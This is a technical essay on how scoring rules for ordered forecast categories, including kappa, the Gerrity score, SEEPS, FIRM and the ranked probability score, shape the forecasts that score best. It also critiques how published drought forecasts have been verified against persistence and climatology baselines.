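At threshold $k$, the Gerrity score penalizes a miss $(1-e_k)/e_k$ times as heavily as a false alarm, so the required probability $F/(M+F)$ equals $e_k$, the climatological probability of passing that threshold.

Taggart and Loveday prove a general form of this result. In this example, adding the probabilities from the mildest class upwards gives running totals of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 for the forecaster's belief, and 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for climatology. The crossing point is the class from which the belief's total is always at or above the climatological total, having been at or below it in every milder class. Here it is class 3, because the belief's total stays lower until both reach 1.

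If there is only one crossing point, naming it is optimal under every score in the family that includes the Gerrity score, SEEPS and Barnston's revision, whatever the weights on the thresholds. A forecaster judged by any of these scores therefore does best to name the class towards which the evidence has shifted the odds, even if that class remains unlikely.

With rare classes, this leads to frequent false alarms. The official frequency of exceptional drought is 2%. If a forecaster puts its probability at 3% and thinks each milder threshold is also more likely than usual to be passed, they should forecast exceptional drought, even though they expect to be wrong 97 times out of 100. Taggart and colleagues warn that this could erode public trust. They add that if the frequencies come from the cases being scored, the probability at which forecasters should issue a warning may shift from 5% to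 2% during the scoring period.

There can be more than one crossing point. Suppose three classes normally occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 75%, 5% and 20%. The lowest and highest classes are both more likely than usual, and both are crossing points. Under the SEEPS penalties, naming the highest class is better. With probabilities of 75%, 14% and 11%, the crossing points would be the same, but naming the lowest class would be better.

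LEPS for classes is equitable but doesn't follow the crossing-point rule. In the Australian example, the middle class is the only crossing point, yet LEPS favours the top class.

To show the effect on rainfall forecasts, Taggart and Loveday imagine one weather system crossing nine places. At every place the forecaster expects a 65% chance of rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The places differ only in climate, with rain on 10% of days in the driest and 90% in the wettest. The forecaster must forecast a single amount of rain for each place.

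The forecaster's median is 2.5 mm everywhere, and the forecaster believes the chance of exceeding 11.6 mm is less than 2.5%. Under the continuous version of LEPS, the best forecast still falls from 11.6 mm in the driest place to zero in the wettest. SEEPS favours forecasting heavy rain (more than about 6 mm) where rain falls on 40% of days or fewer, and a dry day where it falls on 70% or more. Someone reading a map of the best forecasts under SEEPS would need to know each place's climate to work out what the forecaster expected.

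People often defend equitable scores by saying they encourage forecasters to name each class about as often as it occurs. Taggart and Loveday tested this with perfectly reliable, normally distributed forecasts and three equally common classes. Their formulas give the following shares of forecasts that name the middle class, which occurs a third of the time.

| Correlation between expected value and outcome | Middle class named: class containing the mean | Middle class named: class containing the crossing point |
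|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 66% | 8% |
| 0.89 | 37% | 21% |

A forecaster who names the class containing the mean chooses the middle class too often. Equitable scores replace this bias with another, since a forecaster who follows the Gerrity score chooses the middle class too rarely. In this example, the second bias is larger when the outcome is fairly predictable.

### What quadratic kappa rewards

Kappa has no fixed penalty for an individual forecast, because its chance term depends on all the forecasts. The incentive is easiest to see if the forecaster can issue any number, not just a whole class. In the example, the expected class is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7.

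Let $m$ be the expected class in each case. If the forecaster's probabilities are reliable, $m$ has the same mean as the observations, and its correlation with them is $r = s_m/s_o$. What remains of the observation, $o-m$, is uncorrelated with anything the forecaster could calculate from the available information. The covariance of any forecast $f$ with the observations therefore equals its covariance with $m$, which cannot exceed $s_f s_m = r s_f s_o$. Putting this into the covariance form of quadratic kappa gives

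$$\kappa_q \le \frac{2r\,s_f s_o}{s_f^2+s_o^2+(\bar f-\bar o)^2} \le r.$$

The last step holds because $s_f^2+s_o^2$ is never less than $2s_f s_o$. To reach the upper limit, the forecasts must have the same mean and standard deviation as the observations and rise in a straight line with $m$. The best forecast is therefore

$$f = \bar o + \frac{m-\bar o}{r},$$

and its quadratic kappa is $r$. The forecaster should stretch each expected value away from the climatological mean until the forecasts vary as much as the observations. With a correlation of 0.5 and a climatological mean of 1, an expected class of 1.7 becomes a forecast of 2.4.

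Stretching also increases the squared error. At this correlation, the mean squared error rises to that of always forecasting the mean.

Kim, Luta and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, give the same formula for a measure of agreement between continuous quantities that is calculated in the same way as quadratic kappa. They credit the general result to Bottai and colleagues. The review *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026) repeats the condition that the variances must match. Vaughn and Justice (2015) had published a version for kappa itself in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*. Beckham and Pal (2016) reported in *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* that Vaughn and Justice's paper had been withdrawn because of errors, but the derivation above doesn't rely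 on it.

Matching the spread is sensible for some purposes. Kim and colleagues give the example of converting an older eye scanner's readings into those of a newer one. Doctors may want the converted readings to vary as much as real ones. But a water manager planning for a particular season would usually prefer the smaller error.

Correlation gives forecasters less guidance, because any increasing linear function of $m$ has the same correlation with the observations. A forecaster could report 1.7, 2.4 or 17 without affecting the score, as long as they applied the same function to every forecast.

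### Why the best class depends on the forecaster's record

A similar argument applies when the forecaster must name a class. Let $\kappa^*$ be the highest quadratic kappa the forecaster can achieve over a long series of cases. Kappa is one minus the observed penalty divided by the chance penalty, so the best forecasts are those that minimize

$$\text{observed penalty} - (1-\kappa^*) \times \text{chance penalty}.$$

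Naming class $i$ adds $(i-\bar o)^2 + s_o^2$ to the total chance penalty. Severe classes add the most because they are far from the mean, so they are attractive to a forecaster with a low kappa. The best class is the one closest to $\bar o + (m-\bar o)/\kappa^*$.

In the example, the forecaster should say "severe" if $\kappa^*$ is above 0.47 and "extreme" if it is lower. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about a county could have reason to name different classes because one has been more skilful elsewhere.

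Linear kappa has the same property. The probability required to name a class above threshold $k$ is

$$\frac{\kappa^*}{2} + (1-\kappa^*)\,e_k.$$

A nearly perfect forecaster should name the higher class when it is more likely than not, while one with almost no skill should name it when its probability exceeds the climatological probability, as under the Gerrity score. In the example, a forecaster who gives extreme drought a probability of 0.2 should forecast it only if $\kappa^*$ is below 0.25. Under unweighted kappa, "severe" is the better forecast at any level of skill.

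Some measures for yes-or-no warnings create similar incentives. The critical success index divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Taggart and colleagues note that the best probability threshold for issuing a warning under this index is hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the misses and the false alarms. Less skilful forecasters should therefore warn at lower probabilities to maximise their score. Forecasts made further ahead are usually less skilful, so the index encourages forecasters to issue early warnings more readily. A warning service may want the opposite, to avoid having to retract warnings.

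A fixed annual target can reward forecasters for changing how readily they warn during the year. The Bureau of Meteorology wants its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events each year, with false alarms making up no more than 40% of warnings. If a region's forecasters have caught plenty of events by late in the year but issued too many false alarms, their best chance of meeting the target is to warn only when they are almost certain.

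Training a system directly on kappa can raise its kappa but make some of its probabilities worse. Beckham and Pal trained neural networks to sort photographs of the retina into five stages of diabetic eye disease. They trained one with a proper score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct stage, and another with that score first and then with quadratic kappa. The switch raised kappa, but the number of photographs for which the network assigned almost no probability to the correct stage also rose, from just over 200 to just over 300. They called the resulting probabilities "rather bizarre". A clinic might accept this if it needed only a stage, but not if it also needed to know how likely that stage was to be correct.

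### FIRM: starting from the user's costs

Taggart and colleagues propose setting the directive first and deriving the score from it. Their Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) scores require three choices:

- the thresholds between the classes
- a weight $w_k$ for each threshold, showing how much it matters to be on the correct side
- a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm at $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

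A miss at threshold $k$ costs $\alpha w_k$ and a false alarm costs $(1-\alpha)w_k$. The penalty for a forecast is the sum over all thresholds it is on the wrong side of:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(w_{i+1}+\dots+w_j) & \text{if the forecast class } i \text{ is too mild,}\\ (1-\alpha)(w_{j+1}+\dots+w_i) & \text{if it is too severe,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is correct.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, a miss is three times as serious as a false alarm. If the weights are 1, 2 and 4 from the lowest threshold to the highest, the scoring matrix is as follows.

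| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Forecast 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Forecast 3 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The directive is to name the highest class for which the probability of that class or worse exceeds $1-\alpha$, here 25%. The forecaster in the example gives a 60% chance of severe drought or worse and a 20% chance of extreme drought, so the forecast should be "severe". It should be "extreme" only if a miss is more than four times as serious as a false alarm. The weights affect how forecasters rank but not which class to name.

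The costs can come from an actual decision. Suppose buying feed early costs a rancher $10,000, and a drought without it would cost $40,000. A false alarm wastes $10,000. A miss costs $30,000 more than a correct forecast, because a rancher who knew the drought was coming would still have spent $10,000 on feed. The ratio of the cost of a miss to that of a false alarm is 3 to 1, so the rancher should buy when the chance of drought exceeds 25%.

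In the invented forecasts, A and B each have as many misses as false alarms, so their average penalties are $0.10\,w_1$ and $0.05\,w_3$ for any $\alpha$. A therefore beats B only if the threshold for extreme drought has more than twice the weight of the threshold for moderate drought.

Taggart and colleagues suggest that each weight can be inversely proportional to how often its threshold is passed when the costs are hard to estimate. With the official drought frequencies, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 10.

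| Average penalty with $\alpha = 0.75$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

C makes only false alarms, so its ranking depends on $\alpha$. With equal weights, C beats A if a miss is more than 9 times as serious as a false alarm, and beats B if a miss is more than 19 times as serious. A user who weighs misses that heavily would prefer forecasts that overstate every drought by one class to forecasts that sometimes miss.

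Taggart and colleagues used the method to compare two years of daily rainfall forecasts from an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit, for 110 places in New South Wales. The thresholds were 50 and 100 mm, with weights of 1 and 4, and the penalty for a miss was three times that for a false alarm. The average penalties were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty but 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. The official forecasts correctly predicted the top class on 65 of the 114 occasions when it occurred, compared with 27 for the automated system, but they also predicted it wrongly far more often.

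Following the directive gives the best result only if the probabilities are reliable. The official forecasts would have scored 7% better if their top two classes had required a stated probability of 34% instead of 25%. The automated system would have scored 3% better with a threshold of 16%. The official probabilities of heavy rain were therefore too high, and the automated ones too low.

FIRM also has a version that reduces the penalty when the observed amount is close to the threshold. This version requires the underlying measurements, such as values of a drought index, as well as the classes. It also changes the rule for which class the forecaster should name. If penalties grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold, without limit, and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the forecaster should name the class containing the mean.

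For public warnings, Taggart and colleagues advise using the same $\alpha$ at every threshold, which reduces the directive to one sentence that the public can understand. Agreeing on $\alpha$ may still be difficult if forecast errors harm users differently. For example, no single value will suit both a rancher who can buy feed cheaply and a city that would have to ration water.

### The ranked probability score

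A forecaster who publishes all the probabilities lets each user apply their own costs. Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score for such forecasts in 1969. Let $R_k$ be the stated probability that the outcome falls below threshold $k$, and let $O_k$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_k-O_k)^2,$$

and lower is better. (Some authors divide it by the number of thresholds.) The forecaster in the example reports $R_k$ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. If severe drought occurs, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.21. If there is no drought, it is 1.21.

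Honesty is the best policy at each threshold. A forecaster who believes the probability is $R$ but reports $x$ expects a penalty of

$$R(1-x)^2+(1-R)x^2 = R(1-R)+(x-R)^2.$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when $x = R$. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) gives the sum of $R_k(1-R_k)$ as the expected score of an honest forecaster. Here the sum is 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.49.

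| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's own probabilities | 0.49 |
| Climatology | 0.68 |
| "Severe drought" with certainty | 0.70 |
| "Extreme drought" with certainty | 1.30 |

Claiming certainty about the most likely class scores slightly worse than reporting climatology, even though the forecaster has more information than climatology provides. When a forecaster claims certainty, the score equals the difference in classes, so A scores 0.20, B 0.10 and C 1.00.

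The score is strictly proper, which matters if payments depend on it. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), which proposes a design for a wagering market in forecasts, presents the score as an option for questions with several ordered outcomes.

### The class spacing in the ranked probability score

The ranked probability score still assumes a spacing between classes. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2000), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, point out that its penalty rises linearly with distance, which implies equal intervals. Krüger's formula uses the absolute difference between class numbers, although he describes the score as suited to classes whose differences cannot be measured. Like the mean difference in classes, the score gives every threshold the same weight.

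*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also objects that a user may want to penalise large errors more heavily than a linear penalty does, and that the score favours symmetric forecasts. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6, putting 0.2 on each neighbouring class gives a penalty of 0.08, while putting 0.4 on one of them gives 0.16.

The review describes an alternative by Galdran that sums the absolute differences at the thresholds and squares the total. This solves both problems, but the resulting score is not proper. In the example, a forecaster would expect a penalty of 1.07 before any rescaling for reporting honest probabilities, but 0.90 for claiming certainty about severe drought.

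A safer solution is to multiply each threshold's term by a weight chosen in advance. Each term is still lowest when the forecaster is honest, so the total is too. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the honest report in the example scores 1.21 and claiming certainty about severe drought scores 1.70. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) provides software for weighted scores of this kind. These scores still assume a spacing between categories, but the user can choose it and state it.

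Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, however, generally makes the score improper, according to *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022). Suppose an agency counts the whole score five times whenever extreme drought occurs. A forecaster who believes extreme drought has a 20% chance would then get the best expected score by reporting about 56%.

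### Scoring forecasts after the fact

Defenders of kappa and equitable scores can reply that evaluators often have only a finished contingency table. The forecasters may have recorded no probabilities and followed no stated directive. Taggart and colleagues accept that these measures seem designed to find signs of skill in such a table. If the forecasters didn't know how they would be scored, they couldn't have adjusted their forecasts to suit the score.

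Taggart and colleagues describe a way to estimate the probability above which a forecaster issued warnings. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows two normal curves with the same spread, one for events and one for non-events. Applied to Finley's table of tornado forecasts, it suggests that he forecast a tornado when he thought the chance was above about 11%. The estimate is rough, and the true figure could be nearer 20%.

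The share of correct forecasts would have rewarded him for warning only when a tornado was more likely than not, and the Peirce score for warning whenever the chance was above 1.8%. He probably followed neither rule, so both scores partly measure how far his unstated rule was from the one each score rewards. The same would be true of a FIRM score with an $\alpha$ chosen today.

Rodwell and colleagues defend SEEPS with a test that also uses finished forecasts. They ask whether moving some forecasts from one class to the next could improve the average score. It does so only if the original class occurred less often after it was forecast than it does in general. The test shows that careless relabelling doesn't improve the score, but Taggart and Loveday reply that it doesn't show what a forecaster should say before the outcome is known.

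The defence fails once forecasters know which score will be used, or developers use it to choose between models. Taggart and Loveday warn that SEEPS would favour a model that predicts the movement of weather systems well but produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

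## How drought forecasts have been scored in practice

The official U.S. drought forecast, the Seasonal Drought Outlook, maps where drought will persist, improve, end or develop over the coming season. It doesn't include severity classes, and its publisher scores it by the direction of change. Researchers who forecast the classes have used many different scores, but seldom those designed for ordered classes.

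### The rules for the Seasonal Drought Outlook

The Climate Prediction Center's *Explanation of Drought Outlook Verification* (2014) describes how the center, part of NOAA, scores its drought outlooks. The center compares the Drought Monitor maps from the start and end of the outlook period. It numbers the classes 0 to 4 and counts D0 as no drought, as in the invented example. Because the outlook describes broad areas, the center first smooths both maps by giving each point on a 4 km grid a weighted average of the class numbers within 48 km.

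| Outlook for a point | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drought improves or ends | value falls by at least 0.5 | any other result |
| Drought persists | any other result | value falls by at least 0.5 |
| Drought develops | drought at the end | no drought at the end |
| No drought now, none expected | never (if none develops, the point is left out) | drought at the end |

The raw score is the percentage of scored points that are hits. Skill is the raw score minus the score of a forecast that all existing drought persists and no new drought develops.

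Averaging class numbers assumes equal steps between classes, and the half-class rule applies the same step everywhere on the scale. The rules also discard most information about severity. A forecast of persistence counts as a hit even if moderate drought becomes exceptional, and a forecast of improvement scores the same whether exceptional drought eases by one class or disappears.

Leaving some points out of the score affects which forecast a forecaster should issue. Where there is no drought, a correct forecast of none is left out of the score, while a forecast of development always counts as a hit or a miss. If the outlook's raw score is $S$, forecasting development raises the expected score when its probability exceeds $S/(1+S)$, the same rule as for the critical success index. At a raw score of 70%, the threshold is 41%. Forecasting improvement in an existing drought raises the expected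 score only when its probability exceeds 50%.

Subtracting the baseline's score is a sensible precaution, but the significance of the difference depends on how high that score is. A skill of 5 points is a sixth of the possible improvement if the baseline scores 70%, and half of it if the baseline scores 90%.

### Forecasts given as probabilities

*A Statistical Method for Categorical Drought Prediction Based on NLDAS-2* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that predicts monthly Drought Monitor classes in Texas one and three months ahead. The model estimates the probability of each class from the previous month's class and from predicted indices of rainfall, soil moisture and runoff. Hao and colleagues fitted it to data from 2001 to 2012 and scored its predictions for 2013 and 2014 with the ranked probability score.

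The model beat persistence (a forecast that the current drought class will continue) in large parts of Texas at both lead times. At three months, it did worse than persistence in some areas, including the northeast.

The persistence forecast in this comparison put all its probability on one class, which makes it easy to beat. Suppose a class stays the same 60% of the time, moves up one class 20% of the time and moves down one class 20% of the time. A forecast that gives no change a probability of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.40. A forecast that uses the actual probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% has an expected penalty of 0.32, which is a skill of 0.20 over persistence. A forecaster could get that score without looking at any weather data. A fairer baseline would use the past frequencies of change from each class.

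In *Predicting the U.S. Drought Monitor Using Precipitation, Soil Moisture, and Evapotranspiration Anomalies*, Lorenz, Otkin and colleagues (2017) forecast the probability that drought would intensify by at least one class within 2, 4 or 8 weeks. They used 14 years of May to September data and tested each year with a model fitted to the other years. They scored the forecasts with the Brier skill score, which compares the mean squared error of the stated probabilities with that of climatology.

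In the north-central states, where the method worked best, skill averaged 0.20 at both 2 and 4 weeks, up from 0.15 before the method included an estimate of how close each place already was to the next class. The class alone doesn't show this, and a place just short of severe drought is more likely to cross the threshold than one that has only just entered moderate drought. At 8 weeks the probabilities were noticeably overconfident.

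Lorenz and colleagues also tried persistence as the baseline, but it made the skill scores much higher, so they kept climatology as the stricter test. If, for example, drought intensifies 20% of the time, a persistence forecast always gives intensification a probability of zero and has a Brier score of 0.20, while a climatology forecast always gives it 20% and has a score of 0.16. A forecaster with a skill of 0.20 against climatology would then have a skill of 0.36 against persistence. Persistence is therefore easy to beat when forecasting the probability of a change, although it is hard to beat when forecasting the class itself.

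The score doesn't measure improvement in drought conditions, and it counts a worsening of two classes the same as a worsening of one. It also excludes places already in exceptional drought, which can't get worse on this scale.

### Forecasts scored by squared error

Brust, Kimball and colleagues (2021), in *DroughtCast*, trained a neural network to forecast the Drought Monitor 1 to 12 weeks ahead across the lower 48 states. They numbered the classes from 0 (no dryness) through 1 (D0) to 5 (exceptional drought) and used mean squared error for both training and testing. In three years kept out of training, the error rose from 0.057 at one week to 0.557 at 12 weeks, and the share of variance explained, $R^2$, fell from 0.95 to 0.56.

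On this scale, confusing normal conditions with D0 is penalized as much as confusing extreme with exceptional drought, although neither of the first two counts as drought. Errors in the severe classes also have little effect on the average because those classes are rare. In the test years, the network predicted too little extreme and exceptional drought and too much D0, particularly at 8 to 12 weeks. Squared error encourages this because the best forecast is the expected class, which is seldom extreme when the outcome is uncertain. Brust and colleagues partly compensated by rounding forecasts up to whole classes at the severe end.

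They also examined the drought that developed rapidly in the northern Great Plains in 2017. They had trained ten versions of the network, and the median of the ten forecasts made in mid-June missed almost all of the extreme drought that followed. The most severe of the ten forecasts at each place matched the extreme drought closely but missed the exceptional drought. The published errors are for the median forecast, so they don't show how many false alarms a forecaster would raise by always issuing the most severe forecast.

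*Forecasting Drought Using Machine Learning in California* (Li, Chang and Sherman, 2025) compared four kinds of model on county forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead, using test data from 2017 to 2020. It used the same numbering from 0 to 5 and reported three measures. The third, macro F1, measures only how well the models forecast whether drought would be severe or worse. F1 combines the share of forecasts of an event that come true with the share of events that were forecast, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "severe" and "not severe".

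| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the past 30 weeks | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Convolutional network | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

XGBoost has the lowest squared error, while the LSTM is best on the other two measures. The order of the random forest and the convolutional network also depends on the measure. Li, Chang and Sherman trained both neural networks to minimize absolute error, which probably improved the networks' scores on that measure.

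The models had serious weaknesses in the severe classes that the averages don't show. The LSTM detected 75% of cases of severe drought or worse. XGBoost classified only 23% of extreme droughts correctly and predicted too mild a class for the rest. No exceptional drought occurred in the test period.

### Forecasts scored by matches and near misses

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Hydrological drought prediction and its influencing features analysis*, forecast low river runoff one month ahead in China's Huaihe basin. They sorted a runoff index into four classes, merging severe and extreme drought because extreme droughts were too rare to train on. Their model predicted the correct class 79.9% of the time between 2004 and 2014. It identified 91% of the months without drought, but in the typical grid area it identified no more than half of the months in the most severe class.

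They also calculated a Heidke score for each class against all the others, and got 0.77 for "no drought". They describe the reference forecast as always predicting the most common class, but their formula uses random forecasts that predict each class as often as the model does. The score is therefore an unweighted kappa, which ignores the size of errors.

Hepler and Erhardt (2025), in *Two-stage MCMC for Fast Bayesian Inference of Large Spatio-temporal Ordinal Data*, forecast probabilities for six classes, from no dryness to exceptional drought, at 3,254 places in the lower 48 states. They scored each forecast by the total probability it gave to the observed class and the classes next to it. The national average fell from over 95% for forecasts one week ahead to about 75% for those 13 weeks ahead. They reported no baseline for comparison.

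This measure is lenient. Forecasts A, B and C would all score 100%, although C is never right. With the official percentile frequencies, always forecasting D0 would score 90%, because no dryness, D0 and moderate drought together occur 90% of the time. The test weeks may have been much drier, so the 90% and 75% aren't directly comparable, but the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant forecast would have scored in those weeks.

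Shams, Erhardt and Hepler (2026) later studied the same Drought Monitor data in *Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches to Ordinal Drought Modeling in the United States*, comparing models by the logarithm of the probability each gave to the observed class. This score is proper, but it ignores the order of the classes. If severe drought occurs, a model gets the same score whether it put the remaining probability on extreme drought or on no drought. The researchers scored the models on the full sample of weeks from 2011 to 2020, so the results measure how well the models fit the record, not how well they forecast.

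### The missing measures

None of these studies reports weighted kappa, a Gerrity score or a rank correlation for its drought classes, and published drought forecasts that use them appear to be rare. *A mixed model approach to drought prediction using artificial neural networks* (2019), which covers five classes of vegetation deficit in Turkana County, Kenya, comes closest with a measure based on ranking, an area under the ROC curve of 90%. With two classes, this area is the generalized discrimination score, the chance that the forecasts correctly identify which of two cases had the more severe outcome.

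The version for several classes averages the results for every pair of classes, so pairs that are easy to separate can raise the overall score. Five classes form ten pairs, four of which are neighbours. A model that separated the other six pairs perfectly would score 90% overall even if it averaged only 75% on the neighbouring pairs.

Researchers could fill part of this gap without making new forecasts, by calculating weighted kappa or the Gerrity score from the contingency tables that Brust and colleagues published for all 12 lead times. But a better measure would not solve three problems, because they come from the cases and the baseline.

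### Drought persists

Suppose the 100 cases in the invented example are successive months, and the forecaster always forecasts the current class. The table below has the same totals as the tables for A and B.

| Present class, used as the forecast | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 |
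| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The class changes in 16 months, and this forecaster misses every change. The scores are still high.

| Measure | Persistence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Linear kappa | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gerrity score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
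| Squared-error skill against persistence | 0 | -0.25 | 0.38 |

A's quadratic kappa of 0.90 would look excellent in a publication, but A does worse than persistence, which copies last month's map. Kappa compares A with shuffled forecasts, which could put extreme drought in a month that followed a year of rain. Nobody who had seen the current map would forecast that, so the comparison overstates A's skill. B scores higher than persistence on all three kappas but lower on the Gerrity score, because half of B's forecasts of extreme drought are wrong.

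Weighted kappa can measure persistence, or how closely drought classes at one time match those at later times. *A New Weighting Scheme in Weighted Markov Model* (2019) uses quadratic kappa for this and weights the terms of a prediction model by the results. A forecast that repeated the earlier class would get the same kappa, so that value could serve as the baseline for other forecasts.

It is hard to judge whether a model adds anything without comparing it with persistence, a forecast that repeats the current map. DroughtCast's error at one week was 0.057. If classes change by at most one level a week, persistence has a mean squared error equal to the share of places that change class. DroughtCast therefore beats persistence at one week only if more than 5.7% of places change class.

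A persistence forecast, which repeats the current drought map, would match DroughtCast's $R^2$ of 0.56 at 12 weeks if the correlation between the present class and the class 12 weeks later were 0.78. A weekly correlation of 0.98, compounded over 12 weeks, would give about that value. Hepler and Erhardt found weekly correlations very near 1, although for an underlying continuous severity rather than for the classes. DroughtCast may well beat persistence, but its published errors don't show whether it does.

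The baseline in the California study is also weaker than its name suggests. Li, Chang and Sherman call it persistence, but it averages the past 30 weeks instead of repeating the latest value. If a county spent 20 weeks at class number 0 and then 10 at number 3, the baseline would forecast 1, while persistence would forecast 3.

Persistence is even stronger for indices that add up many months of weather. Next month's 12-month total shares 11 months with this month's total. If the monthly values were independent and equally variable, the correlation between the two totals would be 11/12, or about 0.92. The table extends this calculation to other periods.

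| Months in the total | Correlation one month ahead | Correlation three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

A November 2026 study from Bangladesh, *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, tests five models that forecast the SPEI, a drought index based on rainfall and evaporation, one to three months ahead. It notes that most studies report accuracy without a persistence baseline, which simply repeats the latest value. The models' forecasts of the 6-month index could support early warning up to three months ahead, and those of the 3-month index one month ahead. According to the study, the 12-month index is better suited to monitoring, even though it is the easiest of the three to forecast by repetition because the periods its successive values cover overlap heavily.

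Forecasters can also score the change in drought class instead of the class itself, using "improves", "stays the same" and "worsens" as three ordered categories. A persistence forecast then always predicts "stays the same", and a constant forecast scores zero on kappa and the equitable scores. Scoring the change does not show whether a worsening drought became moderate or exceptional, so it should accompany a score for the class.

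### Pooling places with different climates

Adding easy cases to a sample can make forecasts look better. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which are accurate but of little value. Thomas Hamill and Josip Juras showed in 2006 that pooling forecasts from different places can create apparent skill even when the forecasters have none at any single place.

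Suppose a dry county is in drought 80% of the time and a wet county 10% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies predicts drought at random, at each county's own frequency. With 100 cases from each county, the expected results are as follows.

| | Dry county | Wet county | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought forecast and observed | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Drought forecast only | 16 | 9 | 25 |
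| Drought observed only | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| No drought forecast or observed | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

A forecaster gets a higher pooled kappa for knowing which county is drier. The Peirce score and Somers' D give the same values of 0, 0 and 0.49, so switching to either measure doesn't remove this effect.

The Drought Monitor's percentiles are local, so in principle every place should spend the same share of time in each class, which would avoid this problem. But over a record of two decades or less, the shares can differ widely. Severe drought or worse made up about 10.5% of the California test cases, but less than 0.7% in some counties. The model's macro F1 was 0.90 statewide but about 0.5 in those counties, which is roughly what a forecaster would get by never forecasting severe drought.

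The same caution applies to DroughtCast's $R^2$, which covers the whole country. If the reference is a single national average, the model's $R^2$ rises when its forecasts merely reflect that California was already in a long drought in 2014 and other states were not.

One solution is to calculate skill at each place against its own climatology before averaging, as Lorenz and colleagues did. This is difficult for the rarest classes, because many places have too few cases. A pooled score is more informative if the baseline also uses local conditions, as a persistence forecast does.

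### Neighbouring places and weeks are not independent

The California test has nearly 124,000 county forecasts, but they all come from four years of weather in one state, so they measure scores less precisely than the same number of independent forecasts would. Neighbouring counties share the same storms, most of the drought in one week persists into the next, and overlapping 12-week forecasts are repeatedly scored against the same observations.

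If the correlation between one week's error and the next is $a$ and fades steadily, the average error over $N$ weeks is about as certain as an average of

$$N\,\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

independent values. With a correlation of 0.9, ten years of weekly forecasts for one county are worth about 27 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated all 520 weeks as independent would be more than four times too narrow.

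At 12 weeks, DroughtCast's squared error was 0.135 on the training data, 0.149 in regions kept out of training, and 0.557 in years kept out of training. The error in new regions was close to the training error, probably because the network had already learned from nearby places under the same weather. Of these tests, only the one on new years resembles real forecasting, because forecasts are made for periods the network has not seen.

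Block resampling gives a more honest confidence interval:

1. Divide the record into blocks long enough for errors in different blocks to be nearly unrelated, such as whole years. Keep the entire map together within each block.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Calculate the score from the new record. To compare two forecasters, use the same blocks for both and record the difference.
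4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method needs many blocks. DroughtCast's three test years allow only 10 different combinations, and the two test years in Texas allow 3. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their short test period leaves some uncertainty. Hepler and Erhardt's single 13-week test provides only one block, however many places it covers. Lorenz and colleagues used 14 years, which allow more than 20 million combinations, but even whole-year blocks may be too short where a single drought lasts several years.
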